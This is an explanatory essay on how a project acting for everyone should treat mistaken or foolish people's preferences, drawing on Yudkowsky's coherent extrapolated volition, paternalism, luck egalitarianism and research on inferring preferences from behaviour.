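# Acting for everyone when some people are foolish or misinformed: whose preferences count, and when correcting them is paternalism

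## What it means to act on everyone's behalf when some are mistaken

To act on someone's behalf is to choose for them, or to carry out what they have chosen, for their sake. These usually lead to the same action, but when the person is mistaken, doing as they ask may leave them worse off by their own standards. Trustees, doctors, parents and governments all face this problem. A project that aims at good long-run outcomes for everyone faces it on a large scale, since "everyone" includes people who hold false beliefs, think only of the near term, or ask for things they will later regret. Moral philosophers discuss the problem mainly as one of paternalism, while economists ask which preferences a social decision should respect. Writers on artificial intelligence also discuss it, because a very capable machine that granted wishes to the letter could do great harm.

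### Fred and the two boxes

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay on what a very powerful AI should aim at, illustrates the problem with a simple example. Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two closed boxes, A and B. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows the diamond is in box B.

Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his *decision*. He uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B all the same, and he offers four ways of stating what is wrong with simply handing over box A:

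- Fred will be disappointed when he opens A, and would have been happier opening B.
- If Fred takes A, he will predictably look back and wish he had taken B. If he takes B, he will be satisfied.
- Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose A only because he guessed that this was the one.
- If Fred had known the answer to a simple question of fact, he would have chosen B.

These four reasons rest on different things: Fred's happiness, his later judgement, his current aim, and the choice he would make with better information. The diamond case is easy because all four favour box B, but they can conflict. Suppose box A held a drug that leaves anyone who takes it delighted to have taken it. If Fred took the drug, he would be happy and regret nothing, but he would not have what he wanted or what he would have chosen had he known.

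Agreeing that Fred wants box B does not settle how to help him. Yudkowsky lists six things a helper might do: advise Fred to ask for B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him B, destroy A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into A, or let him take the empty box so that he learns to choose more carefully. Advising him or opening the boxes leaves the choice with Fred, while destroying A takes it away. Moving the diamond gives him the box he asked for and the diamond he wanted, but leaves him too confident in his own guesses.

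Yudkowsky also argues that a helpful person should not act on a guess about a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, because such guesses are unreliable and people are too fond of running other people's lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him. Yudkowsky does not extend this rule to a machine that can grant any wish. In his view, a genie that warned Fred his wish was dangerous, then granted it because Fred ordered it to stop arguing, would not have helped Fred at all.

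Yudkowsky uses *extrapolated volition* to mean what a person would want with more knowledge, more thought and better self-knowledge. What Fred would want if he knew where the diamond was is a small example. Yudkowsky's proposal for a very advanced AI, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), applies the idea to humanity as a whole. In a later summary, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he describes a machine that does what existing people would want it to do if they knew what it knew, could think as fast as it could and knew themselves perfectly, to the extent that most of them would then want the same things.

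### A town and its well

Fred's mistake affects only Fred, and his helper knows where the diamond is. Decisions for a whole population rarely have either feature, so a second case is useful.

A town of 100 people shares one well, which may be poisoned. Closing it would lower each resident's wellbeing by 1 unit. If the well stays open and the water is poisoned, each resident will lose 10 units. Sixty residents think the chance of poison is 5%, and forty think it is 90%. Based on the best available evidence, it is 80%. The town has to decide before anyone can run a better test, and the decision will apply to all 100 residents.

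The residents want the same things and stand to lose the same amounts, and they disagree only about a question of fact. Fred's helper can promise Fred that he will be glad of the help afterwards, but whoever closes the well cannot promise the sixty the same, because the evidence leaves a one-in-five chance that the water is safe.

### Three questions inside "moral weight"

How much moral weight a misinformed person should have involves three separate questions. The first is how much a gain or loss to the person counts in judging an outcome, which is their *welfare weight*. The second is whether to count their *actual* preferences, based on their current beliefs, or the *informed* preferences they would have if they knew the relevant facts and had thought them through. The third is their *decision weight*, which is how much say they have over what happens, for example one vote per person.

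The well shows that the answers can differ. Giving all hundred residents equal welfare weight means that an illness counts the same whether the person who falls ill trusted the water or feared it, but it does not settle who decides. If each resident has one vote, the well stays open by sixty to forty, because a 5% chance of losing 10 seems better to the majority than a certain loss of 1. If the town instead follows what residents would want once they accepted the evidence, the well closes, since all of them would want it closed. Both procedures treat the residents as equals. Closing the well against the vote does not in itself give the welfare of the sixty less weight, and may be done largely for their sake. There may be good reasons to obey the vote, such as people's right to govern themselves, but equal concern for everyone's welfare is not enough to justify doing so. A person's welfare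 also counts equally without a vote, as it does for infants, whose poisoning nobody considers less serious because they cannot vote.

Yudkowsky's essay also separates how much say people get from how much their interests count. He writes that the programmers of a powerful AI deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but that a weak and self-contradictory preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He thinks direct voting is a bad idea while people's decisions don't match their volitions, and he expects coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) to turn into something like direct voting as that gap closes. On this view people gain a direct say as they mature, but somebody has to judge when they are ready. In CEV, the people who build the machine make that judgment first, and then the machine does. The sixty residents would presumably object that they were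 ready already.

### Four conditions, three of them possible errors

"Foolish or misinformed" also covers several conditions that call for different treatment.

Fred and the sixty residents hold a *false belief*. A resident with *short-sightedness* might accept that the water is probably poisoned but drink it anyway because she wouldn't fall ill until next year, and she doesn't care about next year. A person with *confused reasoning* can have the facts and care about the future, yet still draw the wrong conclusion or want incompatible things. Yudkowsky describes a version of Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find A empty. A milder case is someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but would see a much simpler way after another week's thought.

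The fourth condition is having *values that the people running the project dislike*. A resident may believe the evidence, care about next year and reason soundly, but still rather risk the illness than abandon the well her family has always drunk from. The people running the project may find this perverse.

Only false belief, short-sightedness and confused reasoning count as possible errors, because in those cases the person's own aims supply the standard. Fred wants a diamond, so Box A is the wrong choice by his own standard. The short-sighted resident will be the one who is ill next year, and may well wish then that she had chosen otherwise. The stubborn Fred contradicts himself. The resident attached to her family's well, by contrast, fails only the project's standard. Even the first three kinds of case may not be errors, however. The sixty may know something about the well that the experts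 do not, and a person who gives less weight to later years might still do so after reflection.

Some philosophers hold that aims, like beliefs, can be irrational. On their view, a man who gives up his health and his friends to count blades of grass is making a mistake even if he has considered the choice carefully. But they disagree a good deal about which aims are irrational, and a project that acts for everyone would have to pick one of their theories and apply it to people who reject it.

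A helper who declines to call someone's value an error is not obliged to serve it. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to murder Steve. A helper can refuse, and can stop him, because of what would happen to Steve, without claiming anything about what Fred would want if he thought harder.

### Paternalism, soft and hard

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets out three conditions for an act to be paternalistic towards someone: it interferes with their liberty or autonomy, they have not consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. So stopping Fred from doing something may be paternalism if we do it for his own sake, but not if we do it for Steve's.

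Each condition is unclear in some cases. "Has not consented" is broader than "objects", so it also covers people who never learn what someone did for them. Fred would be one of them if someone moved the diamond in the night. The word "only" is hard to apply to the well. Closing it is paternalistic towards the sixty who want it open if the aim is to spare them, but it is ordinary protection if the aim is to spare the forty, who asked to be protected. A real town council would probably have both aims, and it is then unclear whether closing the well counts as paternalism.

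The condition about liberty matters most for a project that might never forbid anything. Passing Fred box B does not restrain him. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition that includes interfering with a person's decision-making for their own good, either contrary to their preferences or with indifference to them. In the wider sense, which is the useful one here, paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, or substituting one's own judgement for theirs, for their own good.

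*Soft* paternalism permits this only when the person did not choose the action in a substantially voluntary way (Arneson 1998, *Paternalism*), for instance because they were uninformed. In John Stuart Mill's standard illustration, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and no one present speaks his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him go if he knows and still wants to cross. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to keep holding him even then. With Fred, a soft paternalist would make sure he sees inside both boxes and then give him the one he asks for, even if it is empty.

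The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates this from the distinction between *weak* and *strong* paternalism, which depends on the kind of mistake. Weak paternalists would interfere only where people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends. They would restrain a man who jumps out of a window because he believes he will float down, but not one who jumps because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. Strong paternalists would also interfere with ends they judge mistaken or irrational. A weak paternalist would therefore not interfere with the resident who is attached to her family's well, but a strong paternalist might.

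### What a "value-aligned" project is aligned with

Discussion of "value-aligned" projects owes much to a promise OpenAI made in its 2018 Charter. The company worried that work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, might become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore pledged to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

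OpenAI's Charter does not define "value-aligned". Its closest statement is that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must look after the beneficiaries' interests, so this duty concerns the weight given to people's welfare and leaves open who gets a say.

The pledge is now in some doubt. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, sets out five principles for OpenAI, and assisting a rival is not among them. He expects only that OpenAI will at times have to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported this as the end of the commitment to step aside, although the Charter, including that clause, was still on OpenAI's website in late June. The newer principles also give decision weight a larger role. Altman wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, and wants users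 to have as much autonomy as the company can reasonably allow. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* went further, praising competition as a source of choice and a check on concentrated power. This praise is hard to reconcile with a plan to identify the one project with the right values and help it win.

"Value" in such phrases can mean different things. Philosophical work on AI alignment distinguishes six things that an artificial agent might follow, and some of these differ even for a request as simple as Fred's.

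| What the agent follows | What happens to Fred |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what he tells it to do | He gets box A, which is empty. |
| Expressed intentions: what he means by telling it | He gets box B, if the agent understands that he asked for A in order to get the diamond. |
| Revealed preferences: what his behaviour shows he prefers | He probably gets box A, unless the agent has watched him long enough to work out both what he wants and what he believes. |
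| Informed preferences: what he would want if rational and informed | He gets box B. |
| Interests: what is objectively good for him | He gets box B if a diamond would make his life go better, and otherwise perhaps something else entirely. |
| Values: what the agent morally ought to do | It depends on the principle. If people may do as they like so long as they harm no one, he might hear where the diamond is and then get whichever box he names. |

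Following Fred's intentions works because he has made clear that he wants a diamond. If he had never mentioned it, the agent would know only that he chose box A. Revealed preferences are hard to interpret because Fred might reach for box A if he wrongly believed it held a diamond, wanted an empty box, or liked the letter A. They also reflect whatever has shaped a person's behaviour, including addiction and the low expectations of people who have learned to want little because they never had much.

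Informed preferences avoid many of these errors, but a well-informed and clear-headed person can still want to hurt himself or someone else. Interests give more protection against this. Most accounts of wellbeing include health, shelter, social relationships and some measure of autonomy. An agent that promoted those would not help Fred injure himself, but it might also decide that he has no use for a diamond. Moral values can combine the other targets, for instance by leaving people free to direct the agent within fixed limits, but somebody has to choose the values.

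All six targets are easiest to apply when one agent serves one person. The town also needs a rule for combining the results for a hundred people. Even before that step, informed preferences are difficult to use, because the residents would all reach the same answer only if the information they were given included the 80% figure, which sixty of them think is badly wrong.

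## Deciding whose interests count, and whether folly reduces the weight

Suppose the town lets each household decide whether to use the well, instead of making one decision for everyone. The forty residents who fear the well stop using it, and each loses 1 unit of wellbeing. The sixty who trust it keep drinking, but the water is poisoned, and each loses 10 units. A doctor could cure them, but the forty would have to help pay. Do the forty owe them as much help as they would owe someone struck by lightning? And the next time the town makes a decision for everyone, should it ask the sixty what they want?

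A project that acts for everyone has to settle how much each person's welfare counts (welfare weight), as with the doctor's bill, and how much say each person gets in decisions (decision weight), as with the vote.

### Harm that people bring on themselves

Luck egalitarianism gives people's own choices more importance than most theories of justice do. It holds that inequalities are unjust when they result from luck but acceptable when they result from choice. *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) describes the ideal luck egalitarian society as one where people's prospects differ only because of voluntary choices or faulty conduct for which they are reasonably responsible. This answers a common complaint about redistribution, that it makes careful people pay for careless ones. The reference entry *Luck egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who credited Ronald Dworkin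 with bringing into egalitarianism the most powerful idea of its right-wing opponents, "the idea of choice and responsibility."

Dworkin separated *brute luck*, which covers risks people never chose, from *option luck*, the results of deliberate gambles. In his view, society should compensate people for bad brute luck, but someone who could have insured against a loss and did not has no such claim. At first sight, the sixty had bad option luck.

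Elizabeth Anderson (1999), in *What Is the Point of Equality?*, objected that luck egalitarians abandon the imprudent. In her example, which Carl Knight retells in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, a driver turns down insurance and crashes, and the luck egalitarian leaves him to bleed to death by the road. The same reasoning would leave uninsured people homeless after a natural disaster. Anderson also pointed out that costly choices are not always foolish. Someone who gives up a wage to look after children or a sick parent becomes poorer by choice, and luck egalitarians seem to treat her like someone who is merely lazy. Knight partly agrees. He thinks luck egalitarians have relied too much on what the market happens to pay, and would have the state top up carers' incomes because their work benefits everyone.

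*Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets* (Fleurbaey 2007) describes a motorcyclist who takes off his helmet for a while to feel the wind in his hair. He crashes at just that moment, falls into a coma and needs a very expensive operation that a helmet would have made unnecessary. If he can't afford it, holding him to his choice may mean letting him die. Fleurbaey gives two reasons why people are reluctant to do so. The first is that the man has fallen below a decent minimum, which we may want to guarantee to everyone whatever they have done. The second is that he was very unlucky. He chose only to ride without a helmet for a while, and with a little luck he would have been fine, so the penalty seems out of proportion to the fault.

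One response is to charge people for the risks they take, but not for how those risks turn out. If one ride without a helmet in 10,000 led to an operation costing £100,000, a charge of £10 per ride would pay for it. Fleurbaey reports that Le Grand accepted a rule of this kind. Dworkin objected that it would end gambling, since nobody would bet if the winners had to share with the losers. Fleurbaey replies that nobody wants to lose, even though people may be responsible for their taste for risk and a good measure of wellbeing should include what a risky life is worth to them.

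Luck egalitarians also deny that they would abandon anyone. Dworkin favours tax-funded health care, arguing that a decent society protects people from major mistakes and that rescuing the uninsured case by case would let careless people live at the expense of careful ones. Other luck egalitarians propose compulsory pensions or a basic income. Anderson thought the reasoning behind such schemes insulting because it implies that citizens are "too stupid to run their lives." Knight answers that the state can give a better reason. Everyone knows that some people will not insure themselves and that a humane society will treat them anyway, so without a compulsory scheme the careful end up paying for the negligent. On that reasoning, the scheme is not paternalistic in the Stanford Encyclopedia's sense, because it does not exist only for the good of the people it compels.

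These replies justify treating the driver and the motorcyclist by adding a second principle. Knight acknowledges that in such cases luck egalitarianism "gives way to urgent need." The theory still has smaller effects. The state may bill negligent patients who can afford to pay, put careful patients ahead of them when treatment is scarce, and stop subsidising someone who keeps injuring himself. So even for these philosophers, folly mostly changes who pays, and it weakens the claim to treatment only when treatment is scarce or the recklessness is repeated.

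Anderson's own theory, *democratic equality*, guarantees all people what they need to stand as equals among fellow citizens, however badly they have chosen. Knight objects that once people have this minimum, the theory does nothing about inequalities that nobody chose.

### Whether being misinformed is bad luck

The sixty differ from the motorcyclist, who presumably knew that helmets prevent injuries. Knight counts a risk as brute luck if the person took it without knowing its possible consequences. That covers a resident who had no idea that wells could be poisoned. The sixty knew it could happen, but they put the chance at 5% when the evidence pointed to 80%. Dworkin's definition of option luck covers risks that a person "should have anticipated," so the answer depends on whether the sixty ought to have known better. For example, a resident who threw the test results away unread was careless,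 but one who asked her doctor and got a wrong answer was unlucky.

Even carelessness has causes that people do not choose, such as poor schooling or a family that distrusts officials. If luck egalitarians count all of these causes as luck, they can hold people responsible for hardly any folly, but if they count none of them, they punish people for their upbringing. Go (2021), in *Two level luck egalitarianism*, lists "untenable metaphysical views about free will" among the standard criticisms of the theory, and that criticism starts from this difficulty in separating luck from choice.

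We can make progress without solving the problem of free will. Fleurbaey notes that people may have less information than others, be bad at thinking in probabilities, or overlook later consequences. In such cases he would judge their situation by the preferences they would form if they were better informed and better trained in assessing risk. In the well example, this standard removes most of the blame from the sixty. They accepted what they took to be a 5% chance of losing 10 units, an expected loss of 0.5, to avoid a certain loss of 1. That doesn't show they would have accepted an 80% chance, with an expected loss of 8. At most, they should be held responsible for the gamble they thought they were taking, which was reasonable.

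Utilitarians avoid this inquiry. Their rule, in words that John Stuart Mill credited to Jeremy Bentham, is "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one." A loss of 10 units is equally bad whoever suffers it and whatever caused it. If a cure uses up 3 units per patient and restores 10, the town should cure all sixty. Carelessness matters only through its effects, for instance if free treatment encouraged people to drink from suspect wells. But giving everyone's welfare full weight doesn't guarantee that everyone gets help. If the motorcyclist's operation used up money that could save five other people, a utilitarian would let him die whether or not he had worn his helmet.

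The utilitarian rule has a practical advantage for a project that acts for billions of people. Luck egalitarianism would require the project to find out why each person believed what they did. Anderson objected to this kind of intrusive judgement, and the project would often get the answer wrong. Unless it can tell culpable ignorance from innocent ignorance, it has little reason to give anyone's welfare less than full weight.

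### The case for consulting everyone

The case for leaving unwise people out of a decision is stronger than the case for neglecting them when they are ill, because a foolish voter can get his neighbours poisoned, while a foolish patient only costs them a share of the doctor's bill. Yudkowsky nevertheless argues, for several reasons, that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) should start from the volitions of everyone alive.

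Yudkowsky starts from the view that the people who build the machine have no special claim to decide. A critic might object that this is only Yudkowsky's idea of fairness, and that a man called Dennis might think it fair to own the world himself. Yudkowsky asks what the critic would have him do instead, but says he will delete the critic's name from any advice. A critic who can't claim the world for himself has no reason to claim it for Dennis, so only general policies are left to discuss.

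The second reason is that any group may be badly wrong without knowing it. In his later summary, Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence. If they had written in their own values, they would have told it to pursue glorious deaths in battle and made their errors permanent. To avoid this, they would have had to ask for something more abstract, such as the changes of mind that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. But the Greeks could have followed this argument without consulting their slaves, because, as Joe Carlsmith points out in an essay on how to treat agents whose values differ from our own, it only supports extrapolating the builders' own volitions.

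Yudkowsky offers another thought experiment to close that gap. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who have the skill to build a superintelligence and enough caution to fear ruining the future of Islam. To find safeguards against errors they cannot see in themselves, they ask what advice they would give to an atheist American Jew who was building one. It must be advice he would accept, which rules out "Follow the Qur'an", and the best argument for it is that he would want them to follow it too. So they would tell him not to trust his present self, and to extrapolate what he would want if he knew more and had thought longer. They would also tell him to include the whole world, because he would never agree to include only Muslims. They ought then to follow the same advice themselves.

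The argument is persuasive only to builders who suspect that their deepest convictions could be wrong. Yudkowsky gives the programmers in his story this doubt but does not suggest that real terrorists have it. For people who do have it, the story shows why sincerity is not enough. The programmers are sincere, yet hardly anyone else would want them to consult only those they consider wise.

Yudkowsky's fourth reason is that leaving people out gives them something to fight over. He compares this to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other write his figure into a machine, and an average would satisfy neither, but both might agree to have the machine work out the answer from the evidence. People who disagree about what is good might likewise agree on a method for finding out what they would all want. Alice has little hope of persuading Carol and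 Evelyn to back a machine that follows only her volition. They would agree only if they expected her volition to match theirs, and then they might as well ask for their own volitions to count too. Yudkowsky therefore calls "everyone alive" a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without discussion because it is the obvious one.

He also considers a compromise that gives everyone a say but wise and kind people a larger one. He strongly dislikes the idea, which he says "smacks of disenfranchisement." Someone has to define wisdom, and if the programmers do it, they are taking over the world by proxy. He adds that if our best people are not good enough as they are, the machine will have to extrapolate them further, and it could then do the same for everyone. On this view, folly is a reason to work out what a person would want with better information, which still gives that person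 a say.

### Why the powerless have a share

Yudkowsky includes very young children, uncontacted tribes and people whose bodies are frozen in the hope of later revival. They can't fight over a machine or even object to one, so the wish to avoid conflict gives its builders little reason to include them. His reasons are that they will live in the future that the machine shapes, their relatives might take offence if it ignored them, and "everyone alive" is a simpler boundary than any with exceptions. He also thinks that ignoring living people because they are powerless is plainly worse than ignoring the dead.

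CEV gives no share to the dead or to nonhuman animals, and Yudkowsky's reasons for this are less secure. He says that including animals could be a mistake, that their extrapolated wishes might be very strange, and that people's own volitions will protect animals if people would care about them on reflection. He admits that the same reasoning would let the builders consult only themselves and rely on their own volitions to protect everyone else. He distinguishes the two cases by saying that people can support the project, let it go ahead or resent being shut out of it, while animals can't. But infants can't do any of those things either, so the case for including them has to rest on fairness to those who will live with the result, and many animals will live with it too.

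Carlsmith makes a similar point about artificial minds. If people already share the world with AIs whose interests matter morally, he thinks the reasons for consulting all of humanity plausibly extend to those AIs. Excluding them because their values differ from ours and would make the future worse by our standards would also justify excluding many humans and, if applied consistently, everyone except the programmers.

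### The case for a narrower group

*In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, accepts most of Yudkowsky's scheme but would start it from a small group of distinguished people. Its author suggests the winners of the Nobel Prizes, leaving out the Peace Prize, as a politically neutral choice that many would accept. The post concedes that "everyone" is the more obvious meeting point, and that a small group might fall under the influence of one person or ideology. It argues that other considerations outweigh this:

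- Recording the minds of seven billion people might be impossibly expensive, and some would refuse.
- A group of similar people would have fewer conflicting aims, so the machine would be more likely to find something they all want.
- Most of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation, a danger that Yudkowsky admits is real, and for which he later proposed a check by vote of the project's contributors.
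- Finer values might get lost among cruder common ones, leaving humanity with a future of mere pleasure.

The author replies to the charge of disenfranchisement that losing a say in the starting point is "a drop in the ocean" compared with the human joy and suffering at stake, and that the chosen few might decide to widen the group later anyway. The author would want al-Qaeda's programmers to consult everyone, but sees no reason to follow the same rule. The author is willing to judge that al-Qaeda's chosen group would be worse than humanity as a whole and that Nobel laureates would be better.

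The practical worries do not require a select group. The builders could consult a random sample instead, as one reader suggested in the comments. With 10,000 people chosen at random, the share who hold a given view would usually be within about one percentage point of the share in the whole population. This would take far less work than consulting everyone and would not rank anybody, although it would not make the participants any more alike.

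The choice of laureates is also odd, since the prizes don't select for kindness. Another reader pointed out that laureates stand out mainly for their intelligence, and CEV is already based on what people would want if they were more intelligent.

The post's best argument for a select group is that it provides insurance in case extrapolation works badly. In theory, extrapolation might bring a Nobel laureate and someone with no schooling to the same conclusions, but if it works badly, where people started would matter. In the well example, leaving out the sixty closes the well, but so does following everyone's informed preferences, so the exclusion gains nothing if extrapolation works. If extrapolation fails, the exclusion does help with the well, but the sixty also lose their say on every later question, including those on which the forty are wrong or have different interests. The choice of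 whom to exclude also rests on the choosers' own judgement, before any extrapolation has corrected it.

### Equal shares and existing power

An unnamed reader, commenting on Yudkowsky's later summary, doubts that one equal share per living person is an obvious meeting point. The reader imagines five people who propose different rules. Alice wants equal weight for everyone alive, and Bob wants it for every creature whose wishes a machine could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to present influence. Dennis would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would count future generations. The reader thinks none of these rules stands out enough to end the argument.

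In the comment, the reader also argues that if the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to break the agreement. Equal shares would give almost every researcher, investor and regulator a reason to break it, since they now have far more influence than one eight-billionth of the total, and they are also the people best placed to stop the project. A powerful AI could make everyone so much richer that even a small share would buy a comfortable life. The reader accepts that this might help with people who only want to live happy, normal lives. But many people also care about how the rest of the world goes, and their wishes will still compete however rich everyone becomes.

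This is a serious objection to the argument from conflict. A rule designed only to keep the peace would weight people by the trouble they could cause, so governments would get a great deal of weight and infants none. Equal shares need a different defence, such as the principle that nobody's present power entitles them to a larger part in deciding everyone's future. That is a moral claim, and Carol may reject it. The builders could still hope she would prefer a small guaranteed share to a struggle she might lose, but equal shares offer her little if she expects to win.

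### People who want others to suffer

Including everyone also means including sadists. This is most difficult for *pure preference utilitarianism*, the view that the right action is whichever best satisfies everyone's preferences overall. Suppose that torturing one person costs the victim 1,000 units, and that each of a million sadists would gain 0.01 units from knowing about it. The sadists gain 10,000 units in total, so on this view the torture is right. Carlsmith thinks the view fails in this case, and also in cases involving merely possible people or AIs that only want to make paperclips.

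CEV looks for agreement instead of adding up preferences, and Yudkowsky wanted blocking an action to be easier than starting one. The victim and everyone who sympathised with her would therefore have a good chance of stopping the torture. But a bad rule for settling disagreements could remove that protection. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a bargaining scheme proposed by Nick Bostrom, in which each party has a random chance of becoming dictator if talks fail. If 1% of people truly want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, then the expected value of failed talks for everyone else is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, which is worse than getting nothing. The 99% would therefore give up the whole future in return for a promise that they won't be harmed. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out the random dictator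 as a starting point for bargaining.

None of this requires a project to expel the sadists. Carlsmith rejects pure preference utilitarianism but still thinks that other people's preferences deserve some weight in their own right. He would tolerate peaceful people who fill their own gardens with paperclips, however pointless it seems to him, but would stop people who use theirs as torture chambers. A project could likewise give a sadist the same medical care as anyone else, and the same say over most things, but refuse to help him hurt people. Carlsmith admits that drawing such lines means taking a moral stand. More knowledge might change some sadists' minds, but the project would have to refuse the others for their victims' sake, just as Fred's helper would refuse to help him murder Steve.

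## Telling a mistake from a difference in values

A stranger who saw only Fred pointing at box A could not tell whether he wanted the diamond and had guessed wrongly where it was, or wanted an empty box and knew that A was empty. A helper should give him B in the first case and A in the second.

Suppose Fred thinks the diamond is in box A with probability *p*, and he values it *v* units more than an empty box. His expected advantage from choosing A over B is (2*p* − 1) × *v*. This is positive if he wants the diamond (*v* above 0) and thinks it is probably in A (*p* above ½). It is also positive if he would rather have the empty box (*v* below 0) and thinks the diamond is probably in B (*p* below ½). His choice of A shows only that one of these two combinations is right.

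Votes about the well are ambiguous in the same way. One resident votes to keep it open because she mistakenly puts the chance of poison at 5%. Her neighbour accepts the correct figure of 80% but votes the same way, because he minds illness so little that he counts it as a loss of only 1 unit. His expected loss from keeping the well open is 0.8 units, which is less than he would lose if it closed.

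### Why watching people is not enough

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys two fields, one in economics and one in computer science, that try to work out what people want from what they do. The fields started separately but arrived at much the same mathematics. Researchers in both assume that people choose whatever they expect to serve their aims best, then look for the aims that best explain the choices. This has worked well in some cases. One group of economists estimated what Danish drivers want from their cars, and calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on fuel could leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut carbon emissions. Google inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of Google Maps' routes by 16–24%.

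Drivers mostly know where they are going, so assuming they are competent does little harm. Assuming that Fred knew where the diamond was would do more harm, because we would conclude that he wanted the empty box.

Researchers usually allow for some error. In the most common model, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes and criticises, the probability that someone picks an option is proportional to exp(β*U*), where *U* is the option's expected value to them and β measures how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best option. This allows for random slips, but people also repeat the same mistake. Suppose a model assumes that Fred knows what is in the boxes and picks the one he prefers nine times in ten. If he picks A ten times in a row because of a single false belief,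 the model will favour "he wants empty boxes" by odds of about 3.5 billion to one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that if we assume nothing about a person's competence, we can't infer their values from their behaviour, even if we know what they would do in every situation. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which gives the value the person places on each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all the person's good sense, biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function. The same behaviour is therefore consistent with the person loving diamonds, hating them or caring about nothing at all.

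The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help. Three very simple explanations fit any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and just happens to act this way.
- The person values doing exactly what they do at each moment, and is perfectly rational.
- The person values doing anything else, and always picks the worst option.

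An explanation most of us would accept is much more complicated, because it has to specify when people go wrong and by how much. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would need thousands of such details. Any sensible account also has a mirror image of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the exact opposite and always acts against their own wishes.

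Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are complicated, but they do not fully prove it. How simple an explanation is depends on the language we write it in, and they admit that someone could invent a language in which the sensible account was the shortest.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share some *normative assumptions*, which we did not learn from observation alone. One might be that a man who snatches his hand off a hot stove did not want to burn it. Any project that sorts mistakes from values will rely on such assumptions, and it is better to state them openly than to think the data make them unnecessary.

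A longer record of behaviour would not remove the need for them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that would produce exactly the same record but call for different actions. It proves that any method using only the record has at least a 50% chance of error in one of them, however long the record is. But the proof applies only to passive observation, and reliable statements of preference or experiments can distinguish the two worlds. Fred's helper can ask him what he wants, or open the boxes and see what he does.

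Researchers can also study people's errors in tasks where the goal is already known, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. In one earlier driving study, researchers assumed that drivers did not want to hit obstacles, and could then estimate each driver's skill. That is still an assumption about what people want, though hardly anyone would dispute it.

### When the helper and the person believe different things

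Some researchers model help as an *assistance game* between a human and a machine. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) sets out the standard version, in which the machine's only aim is to satisfy the human's preferences. The machine starts out unsure what these preferences are and learns about them from what the human does. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this literature assumes that both players know the machine's initial beliefs about the human's goal. The human can therefore work out what the machine will conclude from each action and choose actions that teach it.

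This fails when the machine and Fred have different beliefs about the world. Suppose the machine knows that the diamond is in box B and assumes that Fred knows too. When Fred points at box A, the machine concludes that he wants an empty box and gives him one.

Two parties with identical tastes can still make different decisions if their beliefs differ. Benavoli and colleagues discuss this problem, which they credit to Garber and colleagues. They accept that it undermines the guarantees in earlier work and in their own, including a proof that a machine will never avoid supervision by a fully rational human. They leave the solution to future work.

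One approach is to model the person's beliefs as well as their values. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that if we know how a person's beliefs turn their values into feedback, we can recover how they would score each outcome, as long as no two sets of values would give the same feedback but different scores. With Fred, it is enough to know which box he thinks the diamond is in. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes an assistant that keeps an estimate of a person's changing state of mind and mental limits. But someone has to supply the model of the person's beliefs, because it can't be inferred from behaviour alone. The following tests therefore use other evidence, and each can mislead.

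### Telling the person the fact

The most direct test is to tell the person the relevant fact and see whether they change their mind. If Fred learns that the diamond is in B and then asks for B, his earlier request for A was a mistake. If he still asks for A, he probably wants something other than the diamond.

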